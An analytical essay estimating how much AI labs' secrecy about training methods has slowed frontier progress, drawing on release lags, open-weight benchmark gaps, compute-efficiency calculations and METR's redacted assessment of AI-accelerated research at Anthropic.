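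Labs also release models more often now. A lab may match a competitor internally months before it releases a model, but the lag ends only at release. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average time between the leading labs' releases fell from 213 days in the GPT-4 period to 120 days in the early reasoning period, and then to 51. If an advance is equally likely to come at any point between releases, the average wait until the next release is 107 days at the earliest pace and 26 at the latest. More frequent releases could therefore account for nearly three months of the fall in lags since 2023.

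Some ideas are also easier to copy than others. GPT-4 combined enormous scale with many engineering improvements, while the basic method for building a reasoning model proved fairly simple, at least for a lab that already had a strong language model.

Publication would not have eliminated any of these lags. Anson Ho, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs*, supposes that a lab which understood a competitor's model on the day of its release would still need about three months for a new training run. Subtracting three months from each lag leaves almost nine months for GPT-4 and just over one for o1-preview. The nine months include the time Anthropic needed to get chips and data, so they are an upper limit on how long secrecy delayed Anthropic. The o1-preview figure is less reliable because adding reasoning to an existing model might take less than three months.

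### How methods reach other labs

A lab can't sell a model without revealing what it can do. When one lab makes a breakthrough, the others realise they can do it too and assign people to work on it. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once somebody had shown it was possible. Cottier's account of Google and DeepMind fits this description, and so does the rush to build reasoning models after o1.

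OpenAI had also revealed the direction of its work before o1. Cloutier and colleagues mention that it hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker-playing AI, and published a paper on process rewards, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They write that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on using more compute at answer time. OpenAI left fewer such clues while developing GPT-4, which may be one reason rivals took longer to match it.

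Labs often rediscover withheld methods. Google released a version of its reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 21 January 2025, one day after DeepSeek released R1. Google couldn't have built that version from DeepSeek's paper, so it must have had a working method of its own. In an example Ho gives from biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made little information public.

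Rediscovery keeps the lags short, but it takes a lot of work. Ho reports that two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would need fewer experiments if they could adopt finished methods from the leaders. Some of that compute presumably goes on questions that OpenAI or Anthropic has already answered, and the leading labs probably repeat one another's experiments too. Full papers would reduce this duplication, but catch-up lags don't measure it. Five labs might match a breakthrough within four months and still have wasted most of a year's experiments between them.

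Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former Meta and DeepMind employees founded the French company Mistral in 2023, and by December its Mixtral model scored higher than Meta's best, Llama 2-70B. Meta had published a good deal about its Llama models, though, so Mistral's founders may have relied more on experience than on secrets. Ho points out that people also move in both directions between richer and poorer labs. Nobody has measured how much knowledge they pass on.

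Researchers' movement between countries looks more one-sided. Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior research scientists about $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays $100,000 to $200,000, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes therefore probably spread methods more among the leading American labs than to China. The American labs matter more to whether secrecy slowed frontier progress, because they set the frontier.

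Chinese labs now publish some of the kind of research that American labs stopped publishing. Besides GRPO, DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs to process long text. After R1, several Chinese companies began releasing open-weight models, including Baidu, which had previously committed to keeping its models closed. OpenAI and Anthropic can use everything these companies publish without publishing anything in return. This reduces how much secrecy slows the leading labs, but there is no public evidence of how much they have gained.

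Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. Ho says better data may account for most efficiency gains. If so, open-weight developers, too, are withholding the most valuable part of their methods.

Labs can also use distillation, which means training on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing this with Claude. According to Ho, MiniMax may have collected up to 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of R1's ability to another model.

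Training on a stronger model's outputs transfers only part of its ability, especially to small models. DeepSeek trained several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with R1's 72%. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34%. Ho's rough guess is that this kind of training reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. He also cites Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, as saying that a lab usually has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

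A lab can restrict this route more easily than the others. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so competitors could collect its answers but not the full reasoning behind them. Labs can also withhold their strongest models or offer them only to selected customers.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The most regular measurements of catch-up compare open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since the best closed model reached the same score. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

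Other methods give somewhat longer gaps. In May, Epoch AI estimated an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, for 2026 so far, up from its previous estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post for the AI company Doubleword, Dborin found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's calculation still had open-weight models three months behind on the date in his title.

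The gap is larger in cybersecurity. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October, based on Epoch's own tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

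| Measure | Period or date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capability index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, capability index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| Dborin, 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
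| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | 3 months |

Epoch's three-month average is much shorter than the 16 months that open-weight developers took to pass GPT-4, probably because Epoch defines catching up leniently. In the May analysis, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The scores from 2023 are so uncertain that a model several points behind GPT-4 could pass such a test. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

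The true gap may be larger than either figure. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, which Epoch thinks may be because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Epoch also can't include models that closed labs have built but not released.

The measured catch-up time also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch gives Llama 2-70B about the same score as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 113.6 against 113.0. On the four benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for that period, Llama 2-70B scored 40 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight developers have taken about half as long to catch up in each new period, most recently 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch's figures show no such trend. The claim that models from secretive labs are getting easier to match is therefore much less certain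 than the claim that competitors match them within a year.

### Do developers who publish keep up?

Since open-weight developers stay only a few months behind, their models must be improving about as fast as closed ones. This doesn't show that publishing works as well as secrecy, or that secrecy hasn't held anyone back. Epoch AI's scores on the release dates of important open-weight models allow a direct comparison of open and closed models.

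| Date | Best open-weight model | Best model overall | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 1.0 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 6.9 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 |

Over those two years, the best open-weight score rose by 28 points and the best overall score by 32. Over the longer period from March 2023 to July 2026, open-weight models gained more than the frontier, 48 points compared with 36. They started further behind, because the best model with downloadable weights in March 2023 was Meta's LLaMA-65B, which scored 16 points below GPT-4. Open-weight developers had closed that gap by mid-2024 and have fallen slightly behind since.

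Open-weight models seem to be catching up faster on time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimates that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. If those rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's own results give a doubling time of about 4.2 months for frontier models since 2023, which is close to the open-weight rate. The difference probably depends on which models and dates Mozilla used.

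Even if open-weight models improved as fast as closed ones, that would be little evidence about the effect of secrecy, because a developer that copies the leader after a fixed delay improves at the leader's pace, however good its own ideas are. Open-weight developers learn from closed models in several of the ways already described, and some of them probably train on closed models' answers. Without that help, they would fall further behind. If the help cuts the training compute they need to a third, it adds about 4 ECI points, using the *Rosetta Stone* estimate of how much capability extra compute adds. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, so losing those 4 points would add about three and a half months to the lag, turning a four-month lag into one of about seven and a half months.

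A fairer test would be whether a developer that publishes its methods has ever taken the lead. From GPT-4 to September 2026, none did on Epoch's index, and every record-setting model was closed. But the closed labs also had far more compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI, and Ho thinks this gap explains most of the difference in capability.

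Accounting for training compute makes the open-weight developers look much better. Epoch puts training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and, speculatively, 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out, and it scored only 1.8 points lower with about a tenth of the compute. Moonshot's methods therefore can't have been far behind OpenAI's. Either OpenAI's private methods gave it little lasting advantage in efficiency, or Moonshot got most of their benefit indirectly, from the answers of closed models.

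Closed labs may find it easier to protect their next advances. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert identifies reinforcement learning directly from users' feedback as the first clear technical area where closed labs could dominate. Even with a complete description of that method, a competitor could not use it without millions of customers of its own.

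## How large a slowdown could rising inputs have hidden?

Faster growth in training compute probably hid very little of any slowdown, because the largest training runs don't seem to have grown faster after GPT-4 than before it. Labs' heavy spending on researchers and experiments could have hidden much more, and so could the growing part of the research that AI models have done since late 2025. Secrecy could have reduced labs' efficiency gains by a third without the loss being clearly visible in the capability scores.

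### How fast compute would have had to grow

Suppose that if labs had kept publishing model details, training compute would have grown 4.5-fold a year, as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and algorithmic efficiency would have grown 2.8-fold a year, close to the 2.7-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Effective compute, the product of the two, would then have grown 12.6-fold a year.

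If secrecy cut the logarithmic rate of efficiency gains by a third, efficiency would grow 2.8^(2/3), or 2.0-fold, and effective compute 8.9-fold. The overall trend would slow by

1 − ln(8.9) / ln(12.6) = 14%

The slowdown is much smaller than a third because efficiency accounts for only 41% of the growth in effective compute. To hide the slowdown completely, training compute would have to grow 6.3-fold a year (4.5 × 2.8^(1/3)).

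The table shows results for a range of assumed losses. The ECI column uses the *Rosetta Stone* estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 2.8 points. The last column assumes that the loss began with GPT-4's release and didn't affect compute growth.

| Share of efficiency gains lost | Efficiency growth a year | Slowdown in overall trend | Compute growth that would hide it | ECI points lost a year | Delay by December 2026 |
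|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2.5× | 4% | 5.0× | 0.4 | 2 months |
| A third | 2.0× | 14% | 6.3× | 1.4 | 6 months |
| Half | 1.7× | 20% | 7.5× | 2.1 | 9 months |
| Two-thirds | 1.4× | 27% | 8.9× | 2.7 | 12 months |
| All | None | 41% | 12.6× | 4.1 | 18 months |

Training compute doesn't appear to have grown 6.3-fold a year. Comparisons of GPT-4 with later models gave growth of 3.2- to 3.9-fold a year, and Epoch's fitted trend is fivefold, with sixfold at the top of its range. At 6.3-fold a year, the largest training run would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by April 2026, six times Greenblatt's guess for Claude Mythos Preview.

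However, this conclusion depends on Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. If OpenAI used a third of that amount, compute grew only threefold a year before GPT-4's release and about fivefold a year after. Hiding a one-third loss would then have required growth of 4.2-fold a year, which is less than the fivefold growth that occurred.

But a loss of this size would be hard to detect even without rising inputs to hide it. It would slow the frontier by 1.4 ECI points a year, or anywhere from 0.8 to 1.8 depending on which generation of Llama models is used to estimate the value of extra compute. Epoch's 90% intervals for the frontier's pace are about five points wide, both before and after the break it found in 2024. Even if we knew exactly how fast the frontier would have risen with publication, a loss of less than about 2.5 points a year, which corresponds to losing 60% of efficiency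 gains, could fall within the error. We don't know that rate precisely, since the pace before GPT-4 was somewhere between 7 and 19 points a year.

### Reasoning models as a windfall

Until September 2025, the best models used hardly any of the growth in compute. Their training compute rose less than 1.6-fold a year. If efficiency had doubled each year, effective compute would have grown about 3.2-fold a year, less than half as fast as before on a logarithmic scale, and the frontier would have gained 4 to 5 ECI points a year. It actually gained about 10 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so efficiency must have improved much faster than that.

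Much of that improvement came from reasoning models. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points above GPT-4 and used perhaps three times as much training compute, which accounts for 4.6 of the points. The other 19 points imply that efficiency grew about sevenfold a year. Without the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch attributes to early reasoning models, efficiency would have grown 2.8-fold a year, the same rate used in the calculation above for a world where labs kept publishing.

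The match is this exact only by luck. If we use the other Llama generations, the remaining growth could be as low as 1.7-fold or as high as 16-fold, and Epoch's compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Still, the central estimate gives no sign that rising inputs hid a slowdown. The low estimate would mean that labs lost half of their usual efficiency gains.

It is debatable whether to remove the gain from reasoning methods. The older trend includes a discovery of similar size, the transformer, and labs might have found reasoning methods just as soon if they had kept publishing. Removing the gain makes sense only as a test of whether one lucky discovery hid a general decline.

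The extra gain may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the faster growth in task length since 2024, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will take up a large part of labs' compute. If secrecy has slowed other kinds of progress, that slowdown should then be easier to see.

### Efficiency gains have inputs too

Effective compute treats algorithmic efficiency as an input, but researchers have to produce it by thinking of improvements and testing them. Secrecy might leave efficiency growing at its old rate while making each improvement cost more. Economists describe this kind of process with a production function, an equation that relates what goes into research to what comes out. A simple one for AI is

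g = θ × √(L × X) / A^φ

Here g is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, L is research labour and X is the compute available for experiments. A is the efficiency labs have already reached, and φ sets how quickly further gains become harder to find. θ is how much progress a given effort produces at a given level of efficiency.

The square root gives labour and experiments equal weight, an assumption Cotra also makes. Doubling both doubles g, but doubling only the number of researchers raises it by 41%, because they have to share the same chips.

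Secrecy would lower θ, since researchers who can't read about other labs' work get less out of the same effort. Duplicated work is one way this could happen. In the earlier example, four labs that picked ideas at random spent nearly a third of their experiments on repeats. If a third of both staff time and experimental compute is spent on repeats, g falls by a third, the loss assumed in the main calculation.

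### Spending on researchers and experiments

Experiments cost far more than the training runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth went to the final training runs of models it released, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

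These figures are rough. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch had to assume how many H100 chips GPT-4.5's training run used (40,000 to 100,000) and how long it lasted (90 to 165 days) to estimate its cost. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than a long training run does, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

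Final training runs also accounted for a minority of research compute spending at two Chinese companies that published accounts before listing their shares. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Zhipu AI, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers can skip some experiments, but most of the difference disappears if its video models are excluded, and Zhipu AI's share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide error ranges, the comparison can't show how much experimenting followers avoid.

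Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's research budget would reach about $9 billion in 2025, 1.8 times the 2024 figure. A dollar also bought about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, so the compute available for research rose roughly 2.7-fold. For 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about three times its 2025 budget for all computing. If research kept the same share, its budget would be about $27 billion.

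There is much less information about staff. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to twofold a year. Combining that guess with OpenAI's 2.7-fold growth in research compute gives

√(1.5 × 2.7) = 2.0 to √(2 × 2.7) = 2.3

So total research input at least doubled in a year. If efficiency kept growing 2.8-fold a year while research input doubled, each unit of input produced half as much progress as the year before. Secrecy could explain some of that decline, but ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If secrecy reduced progress per unit of input by a third, once, that would equal only about seven months of the ordinary decline. To notice it, outsiders would need accurate yearly figures for staff, experiments and efficiency, and labs publish none of these regularly.

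### Why the loss might shrink over time

Diminishing returns make secrecy less harmful in the long run than the first table suggests. A lab slowed by secrecy has more of the easier ideas left to find, and its staff and computing keep growing, so its efficiency gains recover.

If research input doubles each year and efficiency would normally grow 2.8-fold, φ has to be about 0.67. Suppose that θ then falls by a third and stays there. After t years, efficiency grows at this fraction of its normal rate:

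1 / (1 + 0.5 × 2^(−t))

The shortfall starts at a third and falls to 20% after one year, 11% after two and 6% after three. By December 2026 the frontier would be less than three months behind where it would have been if labs had kept publishing, compared with six months if the shortfall had stayed at a third.

θ would have to keep falling by about 21% a year for the shortfall to stay at a third. That might happen if each lab's private methods depended more and more on earlier private methods, so that outsiders understood less of the field every year. Other labs caught up quickly with GPT-4 and o1, which doesn't suggest they were being left behind, although labs might match one another's models while duplicating more and more of the work.

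Labs could also have hidden a one-off loss by spending more. To cancel a one-third drop in θ, they would have needed 50% more researchers and 50% more experimental compute than they would otherwise have had. For OpenAI in 2025, the extra compute would have cost about $4.5 billion. If OpenAI could have hired people but not bought chips, it would have needed 2.25 times as many researchers.

An extra 50% is a lot, but frontier AI companies were growing fast enough to manage it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. Some of the money went to serving customers, and labs would have spent much of the rest on research with or without secrecy. Only spending beyond what they would have spent if they had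 kept publishing could hide a loss from secrecy, and nobody has measured that extra spending.

### METR's study of Anthropic

AI help works like extra research labour. The best evidence on its size is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

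METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but it did not test those models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it. The internal access date matters because a lab's researchers can benefit from a model months before the public sees it.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most fitted the data about equally well.

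Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the main analysis might have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Most of the METR team still thought, partly because of evidence they couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

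METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

### How much could AI help have hidden?

If the pace rose 1.9-fold and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution equaled 72% of the old pace. Efficiency gains supply 41% of the ordinary pace in the main calculation, so AI would have more than made up for losing all of those gains. The next table applies the 80% guess to METR's other estimates, although METR made that guess only about its overall conclusion.

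| Estimated pace relative to before October 2025 | AI's contribution, as a share of the old pace | Loss of efficiency gains it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1×, lowest alternative | 8% | A fifth |
| 1.4×, all developers included | 32% | About four-fifths |
| 1.5×, bottom of the main interval | 40% | Nearly all |
| 1.9×, main estimate | 72% | More than all |

Under every estimate except the lowest, AI help could more than offset a one-third loss. Rapid progress at Anthropic since October 2025 is therefore almost no evidence against a secrecy tax. If other leading labs get similar help from their own models, the same is true of the whole frontier.

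The production function gives a similar answer. Cotra reasons that for better methods to double Anthropic's overall pace, they would have to improve two to three times as fast, since growth in training compute also contributes to the total. Because experiments limit what researchers can do, AI would have to increase their effective labour by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. She raises the estimate to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find. Offsetting a one-third loss from secrecy would take only a 2.25-fold increase in effective labour.

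Anthropic's staff gave an even higher number. In informal emoji polls on Slack, an office messaging service, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR (2026) treated the result as very loose evidence and pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing.

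AI help with research can't explain why progress looked healthy in 2023 or 2024, because models were not yet capable enough to do much of it. If secrecy had slowed progress starting with GPT-4, the slowdown would have had about two and a half years to show before this help became important.

If secrecy had already put the frontier behind by then, AI help would widen the gap in ECI points. Suppose the frontier was five months late when AI began to double the pace. With publication, the doubling would have come five months earlier. The delay would still be five months, but the gap in ECI points would double.

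### Other explanations for the acceleration

Part of the acceleration may have been a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above its earlier ones, and the results for released models alone could reflect one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that less likely, as Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. dprkay refitted METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope, and found that the newer slope was still 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. The error bars are wide enough that dprkay also considered whether the whole pattern might be noise.

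In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger offers an explanation more closely tied to secrecy. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's underwent a similar change in late 2025. Each lab sped up once. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI, with AI assistance contributing little.

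If that is right, AI help hid much less than the table suggests, but a leading lab also took about a year to benefit fully from a method that OpenAI had withheld, much longer than the four months DeepSeek took to match o1-preview. Secrecy may not have caused all of that delay, since Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI in 2025 and may have had other priorities. METR's 80% guess points the other way, but it is based largely on evidence that readers can't see.

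### What the redactions reveal about secrets

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic's stated purpose was to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders need estimates of algorithmic progress from inside the labs to measure how much secrecy has slowed progress.

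The redactions are evidence that Anthropic believes its competitors don't know everything it knows. Anthropic would have had little to protect if every useful method leaked within weeks, as Aschenbrenner's stories about San Francisco parties might suggest. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

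We can infer very little from the redactions about how valuable the secrets are. Removing a paragraph has almost no downside for Anthropic, so it would make sense to remove one that had even a small chance of helping a competitor. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), which gave it another reason to be careful with commercial information.

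Anthropic's motive for secrecy may have been safety as well as profit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. A company that wants its competitors to slow down has a reason to withhold anything that might speed them up, even if it doesn't expect to make money by doing so.

The redactions also don't show that publication would have advanced the frontier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record on Epoch's index in November, so a competitor that learned Anthropic's methods might only have caught up. METR examined only one lab, so it couldn't compare Anthropic's methods with what OpenAI or Google already knew.

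Much of the removed material also seems to consist of measurements and forecasts rather than instructions for training a model. These can still help a competitor decide where to put its people and chips by showing that a certain kind of research is paying off, as the release of o1 did. A lab would lose the advantage of secrecy as soon as it released a model that made the success obvious, so some of these secrets may be valuable for only a few months.

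### What the numbers rule out

These figures are hard to reconcile with a slowdown as large as Chollet's lower estimate implies. To cut the overall pace by a third, secrecy would have had to remove 82% of efficiency gains, leaving efficiency growing only 1.2-fold a year. Training compute would have had to grow more than tenfold a year to hide the slowdown. But between GPT-4 and GPT-5, efficiency seems to have grown at least 1.7-fold a year, even excluding the benefit of reasoning models. During that period, AI could do little of the research, and the best models used only slightly more compute.

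It remains quite possible that efficiency growth fell by a third. By December 2026, that would have put the frontier about six months behind where it would otherwise have been if the loss persisted, or less than three months behind if efficiency growth recovered as the research model predicts. If efficiency would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate, the figures for GPT-5 are consistent with a loss of up to about half, which would mean a delay of about nine months.

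That condition may not hold, because research budgets rose so much. If labs that kept publishing could have used the extra money to increase efficiency fourfold a year, and they achieved only 2.8-fold, the frontier would now be five or six months behind where it would otherwise have been, even though efficiency growth never fell below its past rate. In the research model, efficiency growth would eventually reach fourfold a year if research input grew about 2.5-fold a year instead of doubling. Under OpenAI's plans for 2026, its research input would grow at least that fast if research keeps its share of the budget.

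The calculations also can't rule out that secrecy caused no net slowdown. If the prospect of exclusive methods persuaded investors to pay for 50% more researchers and experiments, the extra work would have offset a one-third loss in productivity. Labs may not be able to raise their inputs this quickly for much longer. Epoch AI says capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building data centres even faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.
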